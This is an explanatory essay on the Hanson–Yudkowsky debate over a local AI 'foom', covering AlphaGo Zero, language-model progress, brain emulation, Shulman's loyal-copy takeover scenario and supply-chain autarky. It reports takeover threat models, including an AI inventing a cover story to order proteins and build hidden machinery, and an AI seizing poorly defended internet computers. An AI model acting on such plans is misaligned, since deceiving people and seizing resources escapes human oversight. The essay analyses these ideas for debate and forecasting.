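From reading about cognitive science, Yudkowsky guessed that "probably about ten" insights into intelligence were still missing, and definitely not one or a thousand. He argued that the brain's basic design could not be very complicated, because human DNA amounts to about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of it probably junk, and its thirty thousand or so genes have to specify the whole body. This is a reasonable argument about a newborn's brain, but Hanson was asking how much of an adult's ability comes from what the brain takes in after birth.

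Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have skills people lack, such as fishing for ants with a stick, but that this knowledge doesn't make them better than people at any branch of science, because their minds lack the right design. Hanson thought humans' main advantage over chimpanzees was passing on culture, which brings little benefit until there is enough of it. He argued that if some people were given better brains and left alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of everything it had built up. These examples are compatible, since a mind may need a certain design before it can accumulate knowledge, and then owe most of its power to that knowledge.

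Hanson accepted that a vastly more capable machine was possible, and agreed that a single object from a thousand years in the future, even one the size of a phone, could probably take over the world. In a post on 3 July 2011, he wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general were. For a local takeoff, a team would have to find one insight so powerful that its AI could search for the next one better than all its rivals together. This would have to continue until the AI could learn more in a few weeks than the rest of the world knew. The speed of silicon would not give the team an advantage, because every team would have it.

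Hanson thought such insights were rare, mainly because research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers had also told him that supposedly new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He thought most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously. Yudkowsky had argued that science was a single "core trick" that worked in every field once discovered. Hanson replied that science needed a large enough community but no change to anybody's brain.

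An audience member suggested that one key idea would leak more easily than a vast database of linked knowledge. This is a problem for Yudkowsky because an insight small enough for one team to hold is also small enough for a departing employee to take to a competitor. Hanson, however, argued that if each team has thirty insights that the others lack, no team gets far ahead, but if only one insight matters, a single team might have it alone for a time. That team could then get far ahead, though it might lose its lead if the insight leaked.

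Before the debate, 45 people supported the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards, 32 supported it and 33 opposed it, and many more were undecided. Hanson gained relative to Yudkowsky, but he thought this probably had little to do with him, because contrarians usually win such debates.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, revived the argument. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built the earlier versions of AlphaGo with two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions, and had first trained them on games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games. It played against itself, searched ahead from each position, and trained the network to favour the moves that did well. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, reports that it ran on four of Google's specialised chips, became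 superhuman after three days, and was the strongest version yet.

Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind had discarded it all and built a better player. A single laboratory had done this with a simple design, without the market in specialised components that he thought Hanson's view required. Within two years, and without self-improvement, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against such fast progress. He also acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. If Hanson now thought that similar progress in the real world would be prevented by facts that even very fast minds could not learn quickly, Yudkowsky wanted him to write that assumption down so it could be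 tested.

Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero had added another. He had never denied that there were more to find. His claim was that broad abilities require complicated combinations of tools, in which the details matter more than the architecture. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that were both strong and broad. The brain was arguably one such system, and artificial ones would provide more evidence when they existed. He also thought AI progress had been slow when averaged over all fields, and he had estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

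Go was an unusually favourable case for architecture because its rules let a program generate any number of practice games and determine the winner of each with certainty. AlphaGo Zero therefore still used content, but produced its own. A program can't discover the side effects of a new drug this way. The result shows that inherited human knowledge can be unnecessary where a perfect simulation exists. This is an important discovery about Go and similar problems, but it provides little evidence about most work in the economy.

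After discussing computer Go with Yudkowsky on Facebook, Hanson summarised his view in a post, *How Different AGI Software*. He accepted that a small, secretive team can often innovate well in one product and a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference. But he wrote that "big lumps are rare" and that most innovation comes from detailed practice rather than targeted research. A reader of Hanson's reply about AlphaGo Zero proposed watching whether AI systems kept getting more capable over many years without getting more complex.

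### What language models show

Large language models are a much better test, because they can do useful work in a wide range of subjects. Nearly all of them use the Transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers train it mainly by having it predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing. The basic design fits in a short program, and every serious competitor knows it.

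After the debate, developers made great progress with large neural networks that nobody fully understood, which neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had expected. In 2008, Yudkowsky recalled once telling someone that he was "emphatically not" using neural networks. He also criticised plans to match the brain's computing power and run the best available network on it. He thought people made such plans to avoid having to understand intelligence. Hanson dismissed "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture" as pure fantasy.

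Yudkowsky later wrote that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own position had been. He was unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required" for systems that generalize, and by how fast they improved with more computing power. Deep learning had generalized much earlier and faster than in the view he had defended against Hanson. This supports his old claim that a general mind does not need a thousand separately engineered parts. It also makes the timescale of centuries that Hanson discussed in 2017 look much too long.

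Language models depend on content at least as heavily as Hanson would have predicted. They inherit large parts of human heritage by learning from text that records people's facts, arguments, jokes and computer programs. The same architecture trained on random characters would know nothing. Yudkowsky came closer to predicting how AI would get this content, since he had imagined an AI absorbing the internet. However, he imagined an AI that could already think before it started reading, whereas language models got most of their abilities from the reading.

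The evidence is mixed by Hanson's own test of complexity. The procedure for building a language model is simple, but training produces billions of numbers that encode a vast amount of detail. Hanson was right that a broadly capable system would contain such detail, but wrong that people would have to assemble it themselves.

The success of simple designs also did not lead to a local takeoff. Competitors could read about the architecture and collect similar text, and the top American companies stayed close in capability. Yudkowsky concluded that if more computing power is enough to reach and pass human level, capability could rise quickly before anything like a foom begins, and AI might spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence. This conclusion weakens his 2008 scenario.

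### A few large steps or many small ones?

The history of language models also provides some evidence on whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones. According to an earlier estimate, training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that developers needed that much less computation to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They took a small Transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer itself, improved efficiency only 7.9 times at this small scale, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the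 separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues found much larger gains when they compared designs at different scales. The Transformer replaced the LSTM, an older network that processes text one word at a time, and its advantage grew with the amount of computation. They estimated that advantage at about 77 times for 2017 computing budgets. The other large gain came from changing how developers divided a computing budget between the size of the model and the amount of text. Developers had been using too little text for their larger models, and in 2022 researchers showed that both should grow in proportion.

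| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. The two large steps make up 88% of the total, which looks more like Yudkowsky's picture of a few powerful insights than Hanson's of many small ones. But the figures are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the researchers had to extrapolate a long way to the models of 2023. The earlier estimate was also 6.5 times their total, and many small innovations they did not count may explain some of the gap. They did not test ways of selecting training text, or the more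 recent methods that train models to reason at length before answering.

A large advance does not necessarily give a small team a large lead. Computing budgets for notable models were growing about 4.1-fold a year, so a 77-fold gain was equivalent to roughly three years of that growth. A company that had kept the Transformer secret might have had a formidable advantage, but Google's researchers published it. The advantage was also much smaller at small scales, so a team without much computing power might not have noticed how good its idea was and could not have made full use of it. This makes a large lead less likely for a small team, but not for a rich company that keeps its discovery secret.

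*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough computing power to use them. An AI that made a great leap in algorithms would then have to wait for more computing power to get the full benefit. Real algorithms probably depend less on computing power, but some such dependence would slow down an AI that tried to improve itself by thought alone.

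Some evidence also suggests that content has mattered more than design since the Transformer appeared. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in models with improvements in training text. For models, they compared GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with the more recent OLMo-2. For text, they compared OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages recommended by Reddit users, with UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection. The change in text made the larger difference, although they call it naive to conclude that most progress from 2019 to 2024 was just better data engineering. This is compatible with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest change in design.

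Getting better text also depends partly on method. Developers now train separate programs to predict which documents will most improve a model, and one company can do this by itself with pages that millions of people wrote. Hanson expected AI projects to remain dependent on exchange with the rest of the world because they would need content. But a project can take text from the open web without giving the writers anything in return.

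## Would brain emulation come first, and would it stay competitive?

Hanson doubted that AI researchers would soon find powerful new insights into thinking, and he expected machines to gain human abilities through whole brain emulation instead. An emulation, or em, copies a mind's architecture and content together, so its makers would not have to rediscover either. Hanson described this scenario in detail to show how machines could transform the world economy without one project taking over. Carl Shulman, however, thought ems would make a takeover easier.

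### What an emulation needs

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out what such a copy would require. Their roadmap grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford that Hanson took part in. In their terms, a simulation only has to reproduce a system's outward behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour, down to some chosen level of detail. For example, a program that emulates an old computer copies what the processor and memory do with stored information but usually ignores the electronics.

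Researchers would first scan a dead brain by preserving it, cutting it into extremely thin slices and imaging them under a microscope. Software would then trace each neuron and find the synapses, where neurons connect. Researchers would also need cell models, which are rules for how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change. A scan shows a neuron's shape but not its behaviour, so they would have to infer the behaviour from the shape. Finally, they would need enough computing power to run all the cell models together, along with a simulated body and surroundings. According to Fight Aging!'s *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation*, the 2008 roadmap found that microscopes needed only modest improvements. Automating the scanning and image processing would be harder, and working out how neurons function from their structure would take a separate research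 effort.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought a project could emulate the brain without understanding how its parts produce intelligence. It would need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which the brain changes from moment to moment. But nobody knew how much detail was necessary, and this greatly affected the computing power required. In their roadmap, they expected that if computers kept improving at the same rate, they could run a human brain as a network of spiking neurons (cells that signal with brief electrical pulses) by 2019, and as a more detailed electrical model by 2033.

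### Which would come first?

Emulation therefore looked like a large engineering project with a known goal, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that nobody in AI had a clear measure of how far away success was. Hanson similarly extended current trends to estimate that emulation would take two to six decades, arriving between 2028 and 2068. For hand-coded AI, he accepted the opinion of most older researchers that success was many decades off. But his range for emulation was less solid than it looked, because an em needs scanning, cell models and computing power all at once, and the understanding of neurons had no trend comparable to the long, regular one in computing power.

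Yudkowsky accepted that copying the brain would work eventually, but he saw it as another way to avoid understanding intelligence, like trying to build a flying machine while knowing only that birds somehow fly. He also thought the brain was a bad thing to copy, because its neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and psychologists had found many simple problems on which people reliably fail. These are good reasons to prefer a designed mind, but they don't show that one would be ready before an emulation.

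*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives a better argument about timing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Researchers who model parts of the brain are likely to learn principles that help with designing AI, and they could use them long before they knew every detail needed for an exact copy. Progress towards emulation would therefore speed up its main rival, AI that doesn't copy a brain. Hanson was not persuaded, and as of 2024 he still expected ems to arrive before other cheap forms of AGI.

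### Hanson's scenario

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson assumed that no other kind of machine intelligence existed yet. An em that costs more than any human worker, after allowing for its speed, has little direct value, but exclusive rights to one that costs less than most workers would be worth many trillions of dollars. Hanson thought society might gain from spending a trillion dollars on a project with a 1% chance of success, which implies that success would be worth at least $100 trillion. But investors would keep only a small part of this, and he doubted that anyone who controlled a trillion dollars would believe in the project. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. A 1% chance of success justifies spending that much if the winner expects to keep $100 billion.

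Most of these projects would fail within a decade, since few investors accept losses for longer. Eventually one would produce an em that was "clearly sane and cooperative". Hanson could not imagine many different methods of emulation, so he expected the rivals to be following similar paths. News of the success would also bring them enormous investment. He therefore found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

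The leader would next try to make its em cheaper by testing many ways to simplify the model, checking each time that the em stayed sane. Hanson expected easy savings of several orders of magnitude, then slower progress through many small improvements. Some project would start selling ems once they cost much less than the wages of a profession whose members it could scan. Selling them might expose its secrets, but the revenue would be too tempting to refuse. Regulators and customers might still take months or years to accept the product. The first group to make an em might not be the first to sell one, and a third group might be the first to make ems very cheap, which would bring in much more money.

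Many competitors would then own ems. They would put the fastest ones on urgent work, such as designing better computer chips, and build as many workers as they needed. The world economy would settle into a faster growth mode, and within a few years it might reach a still faster one or the ultimate limits to growth. Hanson expected much more inequality than computers had caused, and thought a leading nation might dominate the world as Britain once did. But he expected the differences to come mostly from culture, competing standards, marketing and regulation, as they had with computers.

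Yudkowsky did not see how anyone could make an em thousands of times more efficient without understanding how its mind worked, and he thought that anyone who could do so could also make it smarter. Hanson replied that the first em would probably copy far more detail than necessary, so its makers could make it much more efficient by leaving things out. This is plausible for biological detail that doesn't affect thought, but nobody knew how much of the brain's detail fit that description.

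In 2011 Hanson conceded a more serious difficulty, which is that emulation has a sharp threshold. A model that is almost right does nothing useful, while one that works has all the abilities of the person scanned. How much power this gives the first project depends on which technology is ready last. If it is computing power, the first ems will be expensive and few. If it is scanning, Hanson expected a big consortium to form and pay for the final scan. But if computers are already cheap when somebody gets the cell models right, one team could suddenly run many fast ems. Hanson called this "more of a risk scenario", though he thought it relatively unlikely.

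### Copies of loyal experts

Shulman argued in 2008 that the first project could do a great deal with even a short lead. A billion-dollar project might employ thousands of scientists of mixed ability. Once an em costs less to run than a scientist's salary, the project can scan its best people and copy them. Only the supply of computers then limits how many experts it has. Its millions of new workers would also begin with exactly the same aims, so they could cooperate on a scale that no company or cartel has managed.

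In Shulman's most detailed version, a government that controls much of the world's computing hardware runs the project. It scans a few able people it trusts and tests their copies exhaustively for loyalty, some to destruction. It also repeatedly resets the copies to earlier saved states so that their values cannot drift. Some copies operate military robots, some watch the population, and others work at enormous speed on improving the ems. Within days of building up their own infrastructure, they extend their control to the rest of the planet, creating a singleton with the values of the national project.

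Hanson answered that companies would scan people chosen for their sanity and earning power, who were unlikely to be pathologically loyal. Twins fight and ideological movements split, so he expected copies to come into conflict too, and he thought it would take time to learn how to change human nature. Shulman replied that a project could keep its ems loyal without that knowledge by returning them to a saved state. But this also erases whatever they have learned since, so Shulman wanted earlier versions to test how learning affected later ones. The scheme depends on how reliable those tests are.

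A private project would need to get computers without a government's help. Shulman suggested that its ems could write books, music and games to sell online without leaving the project's own servers, or that the project could secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled server farms. Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion", because having wealth does not necessarily help anyone find new ways to get more. When Yudkowsky said that the leader would get the cheapest research, Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, which is what an owner gives up by using something instead of selling it.

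Suppose an em costs $10 an hour to run and could earn $100 an hour working for others. A firm that uses the em for its own research gives up that $100, the same amount a rival pays a human expert. Hanson is right if the firm has a fixed number of computers and can hire out all of its ems. But if it can rent more computers at the old price, or cannot sell em labour widely without losing its secret, an extra researcher costs it much less than $100. Shulman expected the firm to keep its secret for a while because selling the technology would destroy its monopoly. Miller pointed out that a rival with good long-term prospects could still borrow all the money it wanted. That helps Hanson's case, but the rival could not quickly hire a million experts with the money, whereas the leader could copy its ems.

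### Shulman's equation

Shulman expressed the feedback between ems and em research as an equation. Let s be the accumulated research on emulation, measured in years of work by a standard researcher. Let h be the amount of hardware the project has, and e the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project then has h·e researchers, and each of them adds one researcher-year to s every year, so

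ds/dt = h·e(s)

Efficiency depends on s because research finds cheaper ways to run ems. Shulman treated h as fixed in the short run and did not choose a formula for e. A simple choice is e = c·s^r, where c is a constant and r is the returns exponent, so that doubling s doubles efficiency r times. The equation becomes ds/dt = h·c·s^r. Dividing both sides by s^r and integrating from a starting stock s₀ gives three cases:

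- If r is below 1, s^(1−r) = s₀^(1−r) + (1−r)·h·c·t. Research grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If r equals 1, s = s₀·exp(h·c·t). Every doubling takes the same time, (ln 2)/(h·c).
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and s becomes infinite when t = s₀^(1−r)/((r−1)·h·c).

The table applies this to a project that has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years and can run 10,000 em researchers at the start.

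| r | First three doublings of s | The same with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9, 14.1 and 19.9 months | 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0 months |
| 1 | 8.3 months each | 0.83 months each |
| 1.5 | 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 months; infinite after 24 | 0.70, 0.50 and 0.35 months; infinite after 2.4 |

Ten times the hardware lets a project achieve in one year what would otherwise take ten, but it does not turn one case into another. This is true for any function e(s), because substituting u = h·t gives ds/du = e(s), which does not contain h.

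Shulman's wording suggests a stronger claim. He wrote that steady doubling requires "a very specific function of s", and a different one for each value of h. He was right that the function is specific, since e has to be proportional to s. But it has to differ for each h only if the doubling time must stay the same. Otherwise, one function gives steady doubling with any amount of hardware. He also wrote that ten times as much hardware would bring "an immediate explosion of improvement in software", and that with little hardware diminishing returns might use up the gains. In his equation, however, diminishing returns are equally strong with any amount of hardware. A true threshold requires some process that hardware does not speed up. For example, if a tenth of the accumulated knowledge went out of date each year and r were 1, the stock would shrink when h·c was below 0.1 and grow when it was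 above 0.1.

However, Shulman's leader can get far ahead without an explosion. Suppose the project with 10,000 researcher-years gets enough computers from its government to run a million em researchers, and r is only 0.5. After a year, its accumulated research has grown about 2,600-fold and its ems are 51 times as efficient. In the same year, a rival that starts from the same knowledge with 10,000 human researchers doubles its accumulated research and becomes 41% more efficient. The lead of about a year that Hanson allowed could therefore be very valuable, even though each of the leader's doublings takes longer than the last.

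This calculation assumes that a million researchers make progress a hundred times as fast as ten thousand do, but many of them would duplicate one another's work or wait for experiments. Shulman noted that a project could reduce the duplication by using its computing power to run fewer ems faster. Ems also could not become more efficient forever. In 2008 nobody had estimated r for emulation software, although researchers have since tried to measure it for AI.

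### Governments and the race

Shulman did not believe any government would leave a brain emulation project in private hands. He thought an American or Chinese president who understood the technology would nationalise the firm, and that governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles. To avoid an arms race, he preferred treaties with inspections. Hanson replied that ems were no more likely to produce a single winner than most other technologies that displace competitors by lowering costs. He said firms and nations would adopt ems because they were profitable, and that ems were "nothing like nukes, which are only good for war". But ems could also supply a million weapons designers, which few other cost-saving inventions can do, so governments would have a much stronger reason to seize the technology.

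In "Billion Dollar Bots", Miller imagined a race between states. The first em might run on billions of dollars' worth of hardware and need ten seconds for a thought that takes a person one. A group with $300 million could rent idle computers for the thousand hours it needed to prove its em worked. Everybody would then know years in advance that cheap ems were coming, because they expected computers to keep getting cheaper, and governments would spend trillions on crash programmes. Miller thought the American and Chinese militaries might face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer that everybody slowed down for safety, but each would do better by hurrying, whatever the other did. He hoped the American lead would be so large that China would not compete and the United States could go slowly, but he doubted this would happen, given China's growth.

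Hanson objected that Miller, like Shulman, assumed people would behave as if they were in a total war, and wrote that there "need not be a 'race' to 'win.'" Whether there is a race depends on what happens to the loser. Both sides have a strong reason to hurry if the winner can disarm the loser, but neither gains much by taking risks if the loser can buy ems from the winner a year later. Miller's prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on Shulman's claim that the first project could take control. The first em in Miller's scenario is also expensive, which makes a secret takeover less likely because everyone would have years of warning.

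### Emulation since 2008

Hanson developed his scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). Most of its ems are copies of a small number of very productive people, and they typically think roughly a thousand times as fast as a human. They live in a few dense cities, their wages fall close to the cost of running them, and the economy doubles every month or so. Copies of the same person form clans, whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders. Here Hanson had moved towards Shulman's view of copies, but he still imagined many clans competing.

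Forecasts of the date remained very uncertain. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, combined assumptions about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience in a simulation based on random draws. In the simulation, emulation had a significant chance of arriving before 2064, if it is feasible at all. The last technology to be ready varied, so the simulation did not settle Hanson's worry about which one that would be.

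Brain emulation has progressed since then, but mostly in small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed maps of brain wiring, called connectomes, and recordings of brain activity.

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About half of all neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged; checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
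| Fruit fly | Complete adult brains, male and female | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons, or 1% |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Very small areas, in clinical settings |

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill more than two billion terabytes before compression. Memory has replaced processing speed as the main limit on running a large model. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes, and a leading AI chip holds 288 gigabytes. With the same memory per neuron, a single human em would need about 4,500 to 9,000 such chips. It would cost far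 more than a human worker, so even if the first scan succeeded today, computers would not be cheap enough for the em to compete.

The cell models are probably the furthest behind. Most connectomes lack the chemical information that determines how strongly neurons affect one another, and researchers cannot yet reliably infer a neuron's function from its structure. They also do not know which biological details an emulation can leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

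In March 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The model's connections could not change with experience, so it could not form memories, an ability any em worker would need. Work on human brains is at a much earlier stage. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect data over five years and train a model of the human brain on it, and reports doubts about whether this is feasible.

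Trained AI has become useful for a great deal of skilled work, while nobody has emulated a mouse. Yudkowsky was therefore right about which would come first, though not because anyone first came to understand intelligence. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will probably invent one. An em would remember the event or report that it could not. This difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to preserve a particular person, but an employer who wants a program written does not need the programmer's childhood memories. Imitating human work was therefore enough for trained AI to compete for the market that Hanson expected ems to create.

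### AI systems that can be copied

Much of Shulman's argument applies to any skilled worker made of software. A company that has trained one capable AI researcher can run as many copies as its computers allow, and his equation does not depend on whether those researchers are ems. Miller's race between states also requires only that governments believe a technology will be decisive. Hanson's expectation of early sales has held up well, since AI companies sell their models' work as soon as customers will pay for it. But they can sell that work without handing over the software, just as Shulman and Yudkowsky said an em project could, so sales reveal less than Hanson supposed.

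Trained AI does not have the sharp threshold that brain emulation has. An em that is 90% right is useless, but a language model with modest abilities can already do some jobs, and developers sell one generation while they train the next. This makes a sudden jump from nothing to a full workforce less likely for trained AI, and gives competitors and governments more warning. A company could still pull ahead later, once copies of its AI do most of its research.

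Shulman's plan for keeping the copies loyal depended heavily on ems being human, because his project could choose people with known characters and long records of trustworthy behaviour. A trained AI has no such history, although developers can test copies of it, restore saved versions and change its behaviour through further training. Hanson's doubts also came from human behaviour, such as quarrels between twins and splits within movements. Experience with people is a poor guide to whether copies of an AI would cooperate better or worse than people do.

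Hanson also hoped that ems would make designed AI less dangerous. In "Wrapping Up" he argued that an AI would have less of a hardware advantage over ems than over people, and that designers could give it more reliable values by modelling it on ems. Shulman expected the em period to be short anyway, because a million ems thinking a thousand times as fast as people might build a superhuman AI within a month. Because trained AI arrived first, people have to manage without ems' help. Any ems that come later will have to compete with machines that don't need computing power to simulate a brain.

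## Could one project outgrow the world without trading with it?

A company whose workers are software still buys its chips and electricity from other firms and takes many of its ideas from other people's research. To outgrow everyone else, it would have to improve faster than the firms and researchers it depends on. Hanson raised this problem in his example of UberTool, an imaginary company that keeps its self-improving tools to itself.

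### UberTool and Engelbart's team

Hanson began with the way people use tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a loop where A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. When the loops are short and the links are strong, a set of tools can improve very quickly for a while. Such bursts usually end soon, and Hanson counted at most three in history that had substantially changed world economic growth. His hypothetical company, UberTool, claims to have found the tools for another, and plans to spend millions on improving them while selling at most a few minor patents.

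Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal or human brains. He said he would also be suspicious if its managers talked about discounted cash flows, because people who really believed in the plan would behave differently.

Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan for using computers to increase people's intellectual abilities, and he was among the first to understand that computer tools could improve one another unusually quickly. Yet the tools his team built did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson knew of small teams that had suddenly gained great power, but of none that had gained it by improving their own tools.

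Yudkowsky replied on 26 November in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He argued that most thinking happens in parts of the brain that people cannot observe and that no computer tool could change. If Engelbart expected cutting and pasting text to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold the share of their work spent struggling with a typewriter, the real gain would be 2%, because the software would not help a writer think of a good argument. Nor would it help an inventor think of better software. Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart had imagined users as able as himself. By contrast, he wrote, 43 people at Microsoft had influenced the Windows Vista shutdown menu over more than a year, with unimpressive results.

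His other explanation was that a small team makes very little of the progress it uses. If a team creates 1% of that progress and its tools make it 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5%. For example, if technology outside improves by 5% a year, the team's improves by 5.025%, and after thirty years the team is 0.7% ahead. Yudkowsky pointed out that companies and universities routinely create obstacles that waste more than a tenth of their scientists' potential, so nobody would notice such a small gain. He compared the team to a reactor in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction.

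Engelbart's team is only a partial test of UberTool, because Engelbart never tried to keep his tools secret, and the mouse eventually spread across the world. The case is good evidence that early computer tools did little to improve one another, but we can learn little from it about a tool that can do the thinking itself. Yudkowsky wrote that "it would be a different story" if UberTool were a mind and could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work.

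### What decides the size of a lead

On 16 November Hanson had asked more generally what determines how far ahead the best firm is when several compete to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. The table gives the main factors from his list, as Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint it.

| Wider lead | Narrower lead |
|---|---|
| Competitors have unequal resources | Competitors need inputs from one another |
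| Past wins help a competitor win again | Information leaks to rivals |
| A valuable resource is cheap to seize and defend | Shared standards help rivals use what leaks |
| A few crucial choices determine quality | Society limits how much a few can win |
| Competitors work for a long time before anyone compares results | Competitors can survive in different niches |

When there are more competitors, the winner is usually closer to the runner-up but further ahead of the average competitor.

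Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and suggested more, some of which Hanson added to the list. Competitors with very different designs will vary more and find it harder to share. Those with similar values will share more, especially if they do not see themselves as racing for a single great prize. Yudkowsky also distinguished designs, which many people can use at once, from resources that one party can keep from the rest. For example, an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs.

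Yudkowsky put most weight on "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson was not sure he understood this idea, and he did not see why past success should help an AI more than it helps a human team with good tools. They agreed on most of the factors that matter in a race but disagreed about what a race between AIs would be like.

One such disagreement was about how much depends on a few crucial choices. In "Wrapping Up", Hanson imagined a project that finds twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling its system's effectiveness and so helping it find the next. The system would become about a million times as effective, which he still thought "nowhere near enough" for a takeover. Another disagreement was about whether an AI project could do without inputs from other people.

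### Dreams of autarky

On 27 November Hanson posted extracts from "Dreams of Autarky", his 1999 essay arguing that futurists expect far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. He suspected they were picturing something like the small tribes of our ancestors, which made most of what they needed. Many people imagine self-sufficient colonies in space, for example, though colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants those. Similarly, the engineer Eric Drexler had imagined small factories that could build almost anything from atoms. Hanson objected that one device would then have to contain an entire automated industry, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors.

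Hanson thought that the idea of a local takeoff mistakenly assumed that progress in a powerful technology depends only on advances within that technology, and that a small group can keep making those advances without help. He accepted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but said that small groups that traded were becoming more capable too and remained far ahead of the isolated ones.

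In "Whither Manufacturing?", on 2 December, he added that production has no general tendency to become more local. A large plant can often produce more cheaply because its output rises with the volume of its equipment, while the equipment's cost rises roughly with its surface area. Equipment with eight times the volume costs about four times as much, which halves the cost per unit. Small plants save on transport and can offer more variety. Manufacturers also employ many skilled people because they do not know how to automate what those people do.

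Yudkowsky accepted most of this and expected automation to increase gradually. But he pointed out that a firm gets much of the benefit only when the last steps are automated, because it cannot run at full speed while people still control some steps. Hanson answered that highly automated production need not be local, since different groups might automate different stages and send one another parts. Yudkowsky noted that computers did nearly all their own processing, although sending information to a distant specialised machine costs almost nothing. Hanson had already observed that computing was becoming less local, and he was right about the direction, since most people now use advanced AI by connecting to somebody else's data centre.

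Hanson also thought that an AI that relied on outside manufacturers would find it hard to build the equipment for a takeover without anybody noticing. Yudkowsky replied that it could invent a cover story and order custom proteins by mail, which laboratories already made. The AI might then use the proteins to build its own molecular machinery. Hanson found this assumption extreme because a week-old AI that had done nothing visible except order a few proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's. Yudkowsky's project would therefore trade a little at the start, but it would need more prior knowledge if it bought less.

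### Absorbing the supply chain

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in "Total Nano Domination", also on 27 November. He agreed that no person, company or country had turned a lead in computing into control of the world. A software company has to buy chips from a firm such as Intel and electricity from a utility, so its own improvements cannot make those inputs better or cheaper. A factory that builds things from atoms could instead make its own parts and solar cells, which Yudkowsky called swallowing the supply chain. A project that absorbs more of the chain can speed up more of its progress by itself.

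Yudkowsky did not think the first group with such a factory would necessarily win. A week's lead might look decisive, since one calculation he cited had self-copying machines spreading across the Earth in two days, but the group would still need time to design weapons or some other means of control. Machines could also become self-copying in stages. One that makes 99% of its own parts may still need an expensive chip from elsewhere, and if twenty-five countries are racing, others will be close behind at each stage. He also expected design and debugging to remain difficult once manufacturing was easy, which would keep many people involved.

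His main worry was that nanotechnology would make small leads matter more. When a laboratory makes a battery 50% better today, the effect may be small, because somebody still has to find a way to manufacture it at a reasonable cost. If nanotechnology could rebuild everything at once, a defence minister might have five minutes to decide how a rival's new battery affected the balance of power.

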